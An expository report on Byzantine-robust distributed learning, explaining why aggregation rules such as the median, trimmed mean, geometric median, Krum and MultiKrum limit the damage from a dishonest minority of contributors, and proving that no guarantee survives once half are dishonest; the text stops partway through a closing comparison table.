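# Provable robustness of learning from partly dishonest contributors, and its dependence on an honest majority

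## What does it mean to learn safely from contributors who may be dishonest?

Byzantine-robust learning is the study of how to train a machine-learning model on material from many contributors when some of them are faulty or malicious and nobody knows which. A contributor may be a computer that calculates updates to the model, an organisation that supplies data, or a person who rates the model's answers. The field's central result is that if fewer than half of the contributors are dishonest, and the honest ones send sufficiently similar material, certain ways of combining the contributions provably limit the damage. If half or more are dishonest, no method that relies only on the contributions can guarantee such a limit.

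The problem is practical because some training runs now admit strangers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that fix a model's behaviour) that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, with no list of approved members. At least 70 different people or groups took part. In an average round, 24.4 of them submitted updates, of which the run used 16.9. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) had already raised the concern about federated learning, in which phones compute updates from data that never leave the device,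 because an outside attacker can reprogram a phone and control everything it sends.

### One round of training

In the standard setup, n contributors each send a report to a server, which combines the reports and updates the model. At most f of the n contributors are dishonest, and δ = f/n is the dishonest share. The server may know f, or assume a value for it, but it does not know which contributors are dishonest.

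The reports are usually gradients. Training a model means adjusting its parameters to reduce its error on some data. The gradient is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) whose entries give the rate at which the error would rise if each parameter rose. Subtracting a small enough multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore lowers the error.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, write a round out as an algorithm. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because each contributor works from a random sample of its data.) In its simplest form the round has five steps:

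1. The server sends the current parameters to all n contributors.
2. Each honest contributor computes a gradient on a sample of its own data and returns it.
3. Each dishonest contributor returns any vector it likes.
4. The server puts all n vectors through an aggregation rule, a formula that turns them into one vector.
5. The server multiplies that vector by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

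In symbols, with V₁ to Vₙ for the reports, F for the aggregation rule and γ for the step size:

new parameters = old parameters − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Then the next round begins from the new parameters. In ordinary distributed training, F is the average. The details vary in real systems. In Covenant-72B, for example, each participant takes 30 training steps on its own hardware, then reports a compressed version of the total change in the parameters instead of a single gradient.

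Other kinds of report fit the same scheme. If contributors send data points, the server can compute a gradient from each one, so a false point produces a false gradient. If they send ratings, the server has to combine several people's ratings into one score, which determines which outputs the training rewards. The survey *Byzantine Machine Learning* therefore treats corrupt data and misbehaving machines as one problem.

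### What a dishonest contributor can do

"Dishonest" here covers faulty contributors as well as malicious ones. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper that brought the problem into modern machine learning, lists software bugs, network delays and skewed local datasets as causes alongside deliberate attack. A broken machine and a hostile one can send the same vector, and the server does not need to tell them apart.

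The assumptions about what dishonest contributors can do (the threat model) are deliberately severe. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume, in the longer version of their paper, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that dishonest contributors can send arbitrary vectors, know the aggregation rule, see the honest reports before choosing their own, and coordinate. Chen and colleagues assume a stronger adversary, which knows all the data in the system, every program that the server and the contributors run, and even the server's random choices, and which may take over a different set of machines in each round. It can lie about the data that the machines hold but cannot alter them. It gains nothing by withholding a report, because the server knows which machines should report and fills in a default value for any that don't.

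No real attacker has all these powers. The proof assumes them because a guarantee against the strongest opponent also holds against every weaker one, including an accidental bug, and does not depend on keeping the aggregation rule secret. However, a bound that allows for perfect coordination may greatly overstate the harm that a few faulty machines would do. If more contributors are dishonest than the f the server allowed for, the theorem no longer applies.

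Researchers call dishonest contributors Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper describes generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors who "may do anything they wish".

The generals' problem has a stricter threshold than a simple majority. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. A loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant says the commander ordered a retreat. The loyal lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying. A single trusted server removes this difficulty because every report goes to one recipient. If the server may be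 dishonest, the stricter requirement returns, but only for the servers. The design in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) copies the server onto several machines and needs at least 3f + 1 of them to withstand f dishonest ones, while 2f + 1 contributors still suffice against f dishonest contributors. From here on, this report assumes the server is trusted.

### The average and the median

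Suppose the model has a single parameter, so each report is one number. Four honest contributors report 9, 10, 11 and 12. Three dishonest ones each report 1,000. The average of the seven reports is about 435, far from anything an honest contributor sent. The median, which is the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 12.

Suppose the parameter is 5 and the step size is 0.1. The average of the honest reports is 10.5, so a training step using only those reports would move the parameter to 3.95. The median moves it to 3.8, slightly too far, while the average of all seven reports moves it to about −38.5.

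The median holds up here whatever the three dishonest contributors send, whether 1,000 or any other number. It is the fourth of seven values, so at least four reports are no larger than the median and at least four are no smaller. Since only three reports are dishonest, each group of four contains an honest one, and the median must lie between the lowest and highest honest reports, here 9 and 12. A modest lie does as much harm as a wild one, since three reports of 12.5 also give a median of 12. Nobody inspecting the list would find those reports odd.

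If 1,000 replaces one more honest report, four of the seven reports are dishonest. The median is the fourth value in order, which is now 1,000. The four dishonest contributors could make the median any other number by all reporting that number instead.

### Why no fixed weighting works

One might hope to rescue the average by adjusting it, perhaps with smaller weights for newcomers. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no such adjustment can work, and the proof takes one line of algebra. Let the rule be any weighted sum of the reports,

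F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

with fixed weights, none of them zero. (For the average, every weight is 1/n.) Suppose that only contributor n is dishonest, and that it wants the server to end up with some vector U of its choosing. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server forms the weighted sum, the honest terms cancel and what remains is exactly U.

The server averages five reports, and the four honest ones are again 9, 10, 11 and 12. The dishonest contributor wants the result to be −10.5, the exact opposite of the honest average. The five reports must then sum to −52.5, and the honest ones sum to 42, so it sends −94.5. The server then moves the parameter in the wrong direction, and the error rises instead of falling. More honest contributors would not help, because even against a million of them the attacker only needs to send a more extreme number. Hiding the honest reports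 would help only slightly, because an attacker who cannot see them can't control the result precisely but can still push it as far off as it likes.

The proof does not cover weights of zero, so the server could still ignore the dishonest contributor. But Blanchard and colleagues remark that it would first have to know who that is. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging a random subset of the reports also fails, because the adversary in their model knows the server's random choices.

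The argument rules out weights chosen before the reports arrive, so a robust rule has to let the weights depend on the reports. The median is an extreme case, since it puts all the weight on the middle report. Covenant-72B uses a milder method, rescaling each submission relative to the median size before averaging so that an abnormally large one cannot dominate. A report's effective weight then shrinks as the report grows, and the attack above no longer works. Rescaling does nothing about a report of ordinary size that points the wrong way, so the run also relied on other checks, including a test of whether each sampled update improved the model on a small batch of data.

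### The breakdown point

Statisticians had a measure for the contrast between average and median long before anyone trained models this way. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the breakdown point, and Donoho and Huber gave it a simpler form for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state that form as follows. Take n reports and a rule T that turns them into one answer. Let an adversary replace k of the reports with anything at all. The breakdown point is the smallest k at which the adversary can push the answer arbitrarily far from where it was, divided by n:

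breakdown point = (1/n) · min { k : sup |T(original reports) − T(altered reports)| = ∞ }

Here "sup" is the least upper bound over all ways of altering k reports. The average has a breakdown point of 1/n, because altering one report can move it arbitrarily far. The median has a breakdown point of 4/7 with seven reports, and this approaches one half as n grows. For large n, one half is also the highest breakdown point possible for any rule that shifts with the data, meaning that adding 5 to every report adds 5 to the answer. The next section explains why.

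The restriction to rules that move with the data is essential, because a rule that always answers 0 has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible, and learns nothing. Davies and Gather give a less trivial example, a slope estimate clipped to the range from −n to n, where n is the number of reports. No adversary can push it to infinity, so under the definition it cannot break down, but with a thousand reports it may still be off by a thousand.

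### Bounded error, small error, and error relative to what

The clipped slope shows how loosely people can use the word "robust". A claim that a rule is robust may mean that its error has some bound, or that the bound is small, and either claim is incomplete until one knows what the error is measured against. Ruan and colleagues work with a condition that keeps these matters apart. Write H for the average of the honest reports. An aggregation rule meets the condition if, for every possible set of reports with at most f dishonest ones,

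(distance from F to H)² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest reports)

where the variance is the average squared distance of the honest reports from H, and κ, the robustness coefficient, is a fixed number for given n and f.

The error is bounded if and only if some finite κ works. For the average, no finite κ works once f is at least 1. When reports have a natural range, such as a rating scale from 1 to 5, every rule whose output stays in that range has a bounded error, so only the size of the error matters.

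That size depends on κ and on how much the honest contributors differ. In the example, the honest reports have a variance of 1.25 and the median differs from their average by 1.5, so the squared error is 1.8 times the variance. If the honest reports were instead 9, 10, 11 and 500, and the three reports of 1,000 stayed the same, honest contributors would still be in the majority and the median would not have broken down. But the median would be 500, while the honest average would be 132.5. The variance would be about 45,000 and the squared error almost exactly three times that. The guarantee would still hold, even though the median would be useless as an estimate of the honest average. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) likewise finds that the bound for robust aggregation in general depends on the differences between honest contributors and on the dishonest share.

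Ruan and colleagues aim for the model that minimises the average error over the honest contributors' data, because the other contributors' data may be unreliable or invented. The server can never compute this target, since it does not know whose reports to include, so it cannot check how far off it was in a given round. The target can also differ from the truth. If the honest contributors report 9, 10, 11 and 12 because they share a faulty instrument, and the right value is 20, a rule that returned 10.5 would have an error of zero by this standard.

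Chen and colleagues do measure error against the truth, meaning the parameters that would predict best on fresh data. They can because they assume that every machine's data come from the same source, so with enough data the average of the honest machines' gradients comes close to the right gradient. This no longer follows when contributors hold different kinds of data. A robust rule such as the median can then miss the honest average even when nobody is dishonest. If five honest contributors report 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, for example, their average is 2 but their median is 0. A server that does not know whether the 10 is a lie has to treat it the same way in either case.

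## Why does the guarantee end at one half?

Suppose ten contributors send one number each, and five report 0 while five report 100. We know that exactly five are dishonest and that the honest five agree. Either the honest contributors reported 0 and the dishonest ones reported 100, or the reverse. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports gives the same answer. An answer of 0 may be off by 100. An answer of 50 is off by 50 whichever group is honest, and no other answer has a smaller worst-case error.

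The general argument is just as short. Let half the reports equal 0 and half equal some positive number z, and let F be the server's answer. Then

|F − 0| + |F − z| ≥ z

because going from 0 to z by way of F cannot be shorter than going directly. At least one of the two errors is therefore z/2 or more. Since z can be any number, no finite limit on the error can hold under both explanations. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the argument in this form and points out that it works even when the server knows that the honest reports are identical. Differences among honest contributors are not to blame.

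When more than half of the contributors are dishonest, only some of them are needed to match the honest group in size. If four of the ten are honest and report 0, four dishonest contributors can report 100 and the other two can report anything. The server still receives 0 from one group of four and 100 from another, and either group could be the honest one.

Tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 100 doesn't help, because the inequality holds for each outcome and so for the average error as well. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) shows that even a guarantee that the answer will probably be close is impossible. In its proof, contributors submit whole datasets. Half the datasets indicate that the right parameter is −1 and half that it is 1, and if the number of contributors is odd, the remaining one indicates 0. Suppose a learning procedure guaranteed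 a squared error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 2/3, whichever half was honest. Its answer would then be within 1/2 of −1 with probability at least 2/3, and within 1/2 of 1 with probability at least 2/3. Both would have to be true at once with probability at least 1/3, which is impossible because no number is within 1/2 of both −1 and 1.

The datasets in that proof can be arbitrarily large, so collecting more data from the same contributors does not reveal which half is honest. Watching them over many rounds of training does not reveal this either if the dishonest half invents a dataset and computes its gradients correctly from that data.

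The argument fails as soon as honest contributors are in the majority. With four dishonest contributors out of ten, every group that might be the honest one has six members, and any two groups of six drawn from ten people share at least two. In general, two possible honest groups of n − f members share at least

(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

contributors. If honest reports resemble one another, each group must resemble the reports that both contain, so the two groups cannot be far apart. At f = n/2 the guaranteed overlap falls to zero, and nothing ties one explanation to the other.

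### The same limit in statistics

Statisticians reached one half by a slightly different route. Davies and Gather proved that a location estimate, meaning an estimate of where a set of numbers is centred, has a breakdown point of at most 1/2 if it shifts whenever the data shift. Their theorem covers much more general cases, but for an even number of reports the proof is simple. Split the original reports into two halves, A and B, and choose a large number t. An adversary who controls half the reports can produce either of these lists:

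- A unchanged, with t added to every report in B;
- B unchanged, with t subtracted from every report in A.

Subtracting t from every number in the top list gives the bottom list. The estimate shifts by the same amount as the data, so the estimates for the two lists differ by exactly t. At least one of them must therefore be t/2 or more from the estimate for the original reports, and this distance grows without limit as t does.

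For a finite number n of reports, the exact bound is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. For seven reports this is 4/7, which the median attains. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credits the bound to Donoho in 1982 and notes that it cannot be lowered.

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, illustrate how abruptly the median fails once half the data are corrupted. They start with 20 random numbers scattered around 0 and move them one at a time about 200 units to the right. After nine moves the median is still close to 0, but the tenth shifts it to about 100. Any other estimate that shifts with the data must also break down by the tenth move if the adversary places the moved points carefully.

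Some methods work almost up to the limit. In *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984), Rousseeuw generated 30 points around a line with a slope of 1 and added 20 bad points in a distant cluster. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, gave a slope of −0.47. Minimising the median of the squared errors gave 0.97, and this method still worked with 26 good points and 24 bad ones. In effect, it finds the narrowest strip that covers just over half the points. Once bad points outnumber good ones, that strip may be one that covers the bad points instead.

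If an estimate need not shift with the data, the highest possible breakdown point is 1, which is no restriction, as Davies and Gather (2004) note in *Breakdown and Groups II*. An estimator that always returns 0 reaches this breakdown point.

That rule passes the breakdown-point test because the breakdown point measures how far an adversary can move an answer, and an answer that doesn't move can still be badly wrong. The argument with 0 and z uses the distance from the honest value instead, so it also covers a server that always answers 0, which is off by a million when the honest contributors report 1,000,000. The limit of one half therefore comes from requiring a rule to follow the honest reports, whatever their values, when another group of the same size could equally well be the honest one. It is not specific to the median or to any family of formulas. Requiring the answer to shift with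 the data is a convenient way to express this demand. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that the original definition of the breakdown point did not include that shift requirement.

### Must a dishonest majority do harm?

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, and a particular dishonest majority may fall far short of it. The proof needs dishonest reports that could pass for honest ones. Davies and Gather illustrate this with two sets of six numbers, where λ stands for a very large number:

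- 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ
- 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.51 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ

In the top row, the distant group is an exact copy of the near one, and every estimate that shifts with the data must break down. In the bottom row, the copy is slightly off. They remark that it is then easy to define an estimate that shifts with the data and does not break down, although the median still does. As a more natural example, they add that if a few points lie very close to a straight line and the other 99% of the data are random noise, it may well be possible to find the line.

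Rousseeuw was less impressed by the bottom row because breakdown is a worst-case idea, so a single bad arrangement is enough to establish the bound. Hampel guessed that an estimate relying on the gap between 1.5 and 1.51 would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 if all the reports could also contain small errors, presumably because moving each number by 0.005 is enough to close the gap. Both objections seem right for a server that expects deliberate attack. If most of the machines were broken and sent unrelated noise, the honest minority could be easy to spot, but a server cannot assume that attackers will behave this way.

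### How the protection weakens before one half

Breakdown is all or nothing, and a rule can do badly long before it breaks down. The robustness coefficient κ, which compares a rule's squared error with the variance of the honest reports, gives a finer measure. *Byzantine Machine Learning* states a limit that applies to every aggregation rule:

κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the guarantee ends at one half by comparing two explanations for the same set of n reports, in which f reports equal 1 and the other n − f equal 0.

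Suppose the zeros are the honest contributions. Their variance is 0, so the allowed error, κ times that variance, is also 0, and the rule must return exactly 0.

Now suppose instead that the f ones are honest, together with n − 2f of the zeros, and that the remaining f zeros come from dishonest contributors. The reports have not changed, so the rule still answers 0. But the honest average is now f/(n − f), which gives

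squared error = f² / (n − f)²

variance of the honest reports = f(n − 2f) / (n − f)²

The error divided by the variance is f/(n − 2f), so κ must be at least that large. If f is n/2 or more, the honest group can consist entirely of ones. Its variance is then 0, so the rule must output exactly 1. But the rule was already required to output 0, and no finite κ can satisfy both requirements.

One step relies on honest reports that agree perfectly. *Byzantine Machine Learning* excludes that case from its definition of κ, on the ground that any reasonable rule would return a value on which n − f contributors agree. The bound still holds without that case. If the zeros are spread out by a tiny amount, a rule with a finite κ must still return almost exactly 0, and the ratio approaches f/(n − 2f) as the spread shrinks.

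The denominator, n − 2f, is the number by which honest contributors outnumber dishonest ones. It is also the smallest possible overlap between two honest groups, which is why the bound grows as the overlap shrinks. For 100 contributors:

| Dishonest contributors (f) | Honest lead (n − 2f) | Smallest κ any rule can guarantee | Corresponding error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
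| 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 2 | 24.5 | 4.95 |
| 50 | 0 | no bound | no bound |

The last column, the square root of κ, gives the error in standard deviations of the honest reports, a measure of their typical distance from their average. The unavoidable error reaches one standard deviation when exactly a third of the contributors are dishonest. Going from 10 dishonest contributors to 40 multiplies the smallest κ by 16, and going from 40 to 49 multiplies it by another 12.

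With 49 dishonest contributors out of 100, the server may receive 49 ones and 51 zeros, and it then has to output 0. If the honest contributors are the 49 who reported 1 and two of those who reported 0, their average is about 0.96, so the rule's error is almost the whole distance between the two groups. A bare honest majority therefore guarantees little more than a finite error.

With seven contributors, three of them dishonest, the bound is 3, so no rule can guarantee a squared error smaller than three times the variance of the honest reports. The median's squared error was almost exactly that large in the earlier example, where the honest reports were 9, 10, 11 and 500.

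Hampel's rule of thumb from robust statistics fits this pattern. For many estimates, the harm grows almost in proportion to the share of bad data up to about a quarter of the breakdown point, and assuming proportional growth still gives usable predictions until somewhat past half the breakdown point. For a method that breaks down at one half, a quarter and half of the breakdown point are dishonest shares of 12.5% and 25%. Beyond these shares, each additional dishonest contributor tends to do more harm than the one before.

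All these figures are limits on what any rule can achieve, and a particular rule may do worse. They scale with the variance, so they fall to zero when honest reports agree. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar pair of indistinguishable problems to find a limit on training when honest contributors hold different data.

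### What the impossibility proof assumes

The proof that no guarantee survives at one half rests on four conditions:

- The contributors are anonymous, in the sense that the server has no reason to trust one more than another. If it knew that a particular contributor at 0 was honest, it could dismiss the explanation in which everyone at 0 is lying.
- The server has no outside information. It holds no data of its own against which to check the reports, and it knows nothing about honest reports that would favour one half over the other.
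- The server must give one answer. If it could return both 0 and z, its list would be certain to include the honest value.
- The range of possible answers is unlimited. If half the raters on a scale from 1 to 5 give a 1 and the other half give a 5, an answer of 3 is off by exactly 2 whichever half is honest.

The attackers need almost none of the powers that the standard threat model grants them. They only have to agree on a believable value and send it, and they can do this without seeing the honest reports or knowing the aggregation rule. Extra computing power would not help the server, because the reports do not contain the information needed to tell the honest half from the dishonest half.

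### What all the explanations have in common

Information theorists have turned the same reasoning into a general test of what a receiver can learn from senders it does not trust. Cai, Deppe and Sangwan (2026) survey this work in *Communication with Adversarial Users* and name federated learning among its applications. Their central principle is that a receiver can reliably recover only quantities that are the same under every explanation it cannot rule out.

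Anilkumar, Sangwan and colleagues (2025) state the principle exactly in *Byzantine Distributed Function Computation*. Each contributor observes a long sequence of data and reports it to a receiver, which may hold a related sequence of its own. The receiver knows in advance the probabilities that link all these observations. It must either compute a function of the true data almost without error or correctly name a dishonest contributor.

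Suppose there are two contributors, at most one of them dishonest, and the reports look exactly as they would if contributor 1 had altered its data, and also exactly as they would if contributor 2 had. The receiver cannot name either without risking a false accusation, so it has to compute a result that is right in both cases. That is possible only if the function has the same value in both. Anilkumar and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient. Their receiver checks whether the frequencies in the reports identify exactly one contributor as the liar. If so, it names that contributor. Otherwise it computes the function from the reports, essentially as they stand, and the condition ensures that the result is nearly correct.

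With more contributors, the receiver compares all the sets of liars that could have produced the reports. If one contributor belongs to every such set, the receiver can safely name it as a liar, remove it and start again. If no contributor belongs to them all, the function must have the same value under every possible explanation of the reports.

This theorem has no one-half threshold and holds even if every contributor may be dishonest. Suppose a single contributor watches a long series of playing cards and reports each one, while the receiver gets a blurred glimpse of each card's colour and no clue to its number. The contributor can swap the numbers around undetected, as long as each comes up as often as it should. If it often lied about the colours, its reports would stop matching the glimpses at the expected rate. The receiver can therefore learn the colours or catch the contributor lying,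 but it cannot learn the numbers. The theorem needs no honest majority because the receiver has outside information, namely the glimpses and the known probabilities, and can name a culprit instead of answering.

The server with five reports of 0 and five of 100 has neither advantage. The honest value is 0 under one explanation and 100 under the other, so no rule can recover it. But a server that may return a short list of answers can list both values, and the honest value is certain to be one of them.

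## How do aggregation rules limit what a dishonest minority can do?

When fewer than half of the contributors are dishonest, a good aggregation rule keeps its output near the honest average whatever they send. The robustness coefficient κ measures how near. Allouah and colleagues call the condition that defines it (f, κ)-robustness, and state it for every group S of n − f contributors. If H is the average of the group's reports, a rule F must satisfy, for all possible reports and every such group,

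‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − H‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖Vᵢ − H‖²

where the sum runs over the members of S and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the group's reports.

The inequality must hold for every group of n − f contributors because the server cannot identify the honest group. Suppose seven honest contributors report 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and three dishonest ones each report 30. The honest reports have an average of 10.43 and a variance of 2.53. The average of all ten reports is 16.3. The median is 11.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, and its squared distance from the honest average is 0.45 times the honest variance.

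There are 120 ways to choose seven honest contributors out of ten, and the median has to be accurate for all of them. One of these groups includes the 30s and leaves out 8, 9 and one of the 10s as lies. The honest average is 19.43, and the median's squared error is 0.74 times the group's variance. No rule can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − 2f), the universal limit from the previous section, which is 0.75 here.

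### The median of each coordinate

In practice, each report is a vector with one entry per parameter. The coordinate-wise median consists of the median of all the first entries, the median of all the second entries, and so on. As with single numbers, each of these medians lies within the range of the honest values for that entry if f < n/2.

A bound for single numbers also holds for vectors. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, so the squared error and the variance are both sums over coordinates. If the inequality holds with the same κ in every coordinate, summing it over the coordinates gives that κ for the whole vector. The variance can still grow with the number of parameters.

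Aggregating each coordinate separately can produce a vector that resembles none of the reports. If three honest contributors report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each coordinate contains two zeros and a one, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The server would then leave the model unchanged, although all three contributors asked for a change.

### The trimmed mean

To compute the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values in each coordinate, removes the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the n − 2f that remain. This requires f < n/2, since otherwise nothing remains. In the example, the server removes 8, 9 and 10 from the bottom and the three 30s from the top. The remaining values, 10, 11, 12 and 13, have a mean of 11.5.

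In one dimension, every value that survives the trimming lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The server removed f values no larger than each survivor, so at least f + 1 values, counting the survivor, are at or below it. At most f of these are dishonest, so at least one is honest. The same count from the top shows that at least one honest value is at or above the survivor. The average of the survivors therefore lies in the same range.

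This proof allows dishonest values to survive if they look ordinary. To find κ, Allouah and colleagues bound the harm that these survivors can do. Suppose q dishonest values survive. At most f − q of the removed values are then dishonest, so the f values removed from the top include at least q honest ones, as do the f removed from the bottom. Each dishonest survivor can therefore be paired with two removed honest values of its own, one above it and one below. At least one of the two is at least as far from the honest average H as the survivor is. The squared distances of the dishonest survivors from H therefore sum to no more than those of the removed honest values.

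The error of the trimmed mean comes entirely from these two sets of values. The distances of all honest values from H, counted with their signs, add up to zero, so

(n − 2f) · (trimmed mean − H) = Σ (dishonest survivors − H) − Σ (removed honest values − H)

At most f dishonest values survive, and the server removes at most 2f honest ones, so the right-hand side has at most 3f terms. The square of a sum of 3f terms is at most 3f times the sum of their squares. By the pairing argument, that sum of squares is at most twice the contribution of the removed honest values, and so at most 2(n − f) times the honest variance. Dividing by (n − 2f)² gives

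κ = 6f(n − f) / (n − 2f)²

If f is a small part of n, this is roughly 6f/n, so the guaranteed error shrinks with the number of dishonest contributors.

The median has no such property. Suppose 50 honest contributors report −1, another 50 report 1, and one dishonest contributor also reports 1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The dishonest report moves the median to 1, so its squared error equals the whole variance even though fewer than 1% of the contributors are dishonest. The trimmed mean removes one value from each end and returns 1/99. Krum and the geometric median, described below, also return 1. Using examples of this kind, Allouah and colleagues show that κ cannot fall below 1/3 for the median, the geometric median or Krum if even one contributor is dishonest.

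### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each report as a single point. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. For single numbers it is the same as the ordinary median, so it is 11.5 in the example. For the three vectors above, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also their average.

Its robustness comes from adding up plain distances, where the average minimises the sum of squared distances. A report a million units away therefore pulls no harder than one that is two units away. Let D be the distance from the geometric median to the honest average H, and let rᵢ be the distance from honest report i to H. A move from H to the geometric median shortens the distance to each dishonest report by at most D, and lengthens the distance to honest report i by at least D − 2rᵢ. Since no point has a smaller total distance than the geometric median, the move cannot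 increase the total:

(n − f) · D − 2 · Σ rᵢ ≤ f · D

This rearranges to (n − 2f) · D ≤ 2 · Σ rᵢ, which limits D only if n − 2f is positive, meaning that a majority of contributors are honest. The average of the rᵢ is at most one standard deviation of the honest reports, so dividing by n − 2f and squaring gives κ = 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)². The ordinary median is the geometric median in one dimension, so the same κ holds for it and therefore for the coordinate-wise median.

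The geometric median has no closed-form solution, as *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) notes, so in practice a server approximates it iteratively.

### Krum

Krum, an aggregation rule from Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the reports it receives. They first considered returning the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but found that two colluding contributors can defeat that rule.

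In the ten-report example, suppose two of the dishonest contributors report 1,000 to shift the average, and the third reports 230.33. The average of all ten reports is then 230.33. The average has the smallest total squared distance to the reports of any number, so the server returns the third contributor's false report.

Krum prevents this by ignoring distant reports. Each report's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server returns the report with the lowest score. With three reports of 30, each report has five neighbours. A report of 10 has neighbours at distances 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so it scores 10. The report of 11 scores 11, and each report of 30 scores 974 because three of its five neighbours are honest, so Krum returns 10.

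A dishonest report can still win, but only if it is close to honest ones. The cleanest proof uses a slightly different score, the average squared distance to the n − f nearest reports with the report itself included. It has four steps:

1. The average squared distance between two honest reports, counting each report's zero distance to itself, is exactly twice the honest variance. Since a score uses only the nearest reports, the average score of the honest reports is no higher than that.
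2. The winner has the lowest score of all, so its score is also at most twice the honest variance.
3. The winner's neighbourhood and the honest group each have n − f members, so they share at least n − 2f. The winner's average squared distance to these shared reports is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the honest variance.
4. The shared reports are honest, and their own average squared distance from H is at most (n − f)/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. Adding the two distances bounds the distance from the winner to H.

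The result is κ = (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), where (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83. *Byzantine Machine Learning* proved this bound in 2026, slightly improving on the factor of 6 that Allouah and colleagues had found. At f = n/2, the overlap in the third step can be empty, so the proof fails.

The original guarantee was weaker. Blanchard and colleagues required 2f + 2 < n and proved that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, provided the honest gradients are not too noisy. With three dishonest contributors out of ten, the standard deviation of an honest gradient must be less than about a ninth of the true gradient's length. They left open whether 2f + 2 < n was necessary. With the slightly different score, f < n/2 is enough.

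### MultiKrum

Krum wastes information because it returns one contributor's report and discards the rest. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running it several times, removing the winner each time, and averaging the winners. They also mentioned an alternative that takes less computation, now known as MultiKrum, which computes the scores once and averages the m reports with the lowest scores. They could not prove that MultiKrum was robust, but practitioners came to prefer it to Krum.

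*Byzantine Machine Learning* gave the first proof, for every m up to n − f. The proof treats the honest and dishonest reports among those selected separately. The variance of the honest group limits how far the selected honest reports can be from H. At most f of the selected reports are dishonest, and the same overlap argument as for Krum shows that these must be close to honest reports, because the server selected them for their low scores.

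The proven bound is the same as Krum's for small m and then falls as m grows. With 100 contributors, 10 of them dishonest, it starts to fall at m = 39 and drops from 6.56 to 2.62 by m = 90, the largest value allowed. If the dishonest share is very small, the bound starts to fall when m is about 17% of n.

### Extreme lies and moderate lies

Now let the three dishonest contributors report 13 instead of 30, so that they agree with the highest honest report.

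| Rule | Output when the lies are 30 | Output when the lies are 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Median or geometric median | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Krum | 10 | 12 |
| MultiKrum, m = 7 | 10.43 | 12.14 |

The honest average is still 10.43. With the trimmed mean, as with the median, an extreme lie does no more damage than a moderate one. The plain average now has the smallest error in the table, because a lie shifts it in proportion to the lie's size. If lies were sure to be small, there would be little reason to use any other rule.

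Krum and MultiKrum do better against the extreme lie. When the lies are 30, MultiKrum leaves out all three and returns exactly the honest average. When they are 13, they form a cluster of four with the honest 13. Reports near that cluster get low scores, and MultiKrum drops the honest 8 and 9. (The table uses the score over n − f reports. With the original score, 12 and 13 tie, and Blanchard and colleagues break ties by contributor number.) Lies of 14 do even more harm, moving Krum's output to 13, but lies of 15 are too far away and the output returns to 10. An attacker facing these rules therefore does best near the edge of the honest reports, where a lie is also hardest to detect.

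### How close the rules come to the limit

The table lists the best coefficients proved in Allouah and colleagues and *Byzantine Machine Learning*, with their values for 100 contributors.

| Rule | Proven κ | f = 10 | f = 25 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.84 | 4.5 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 | 9 | 36 |
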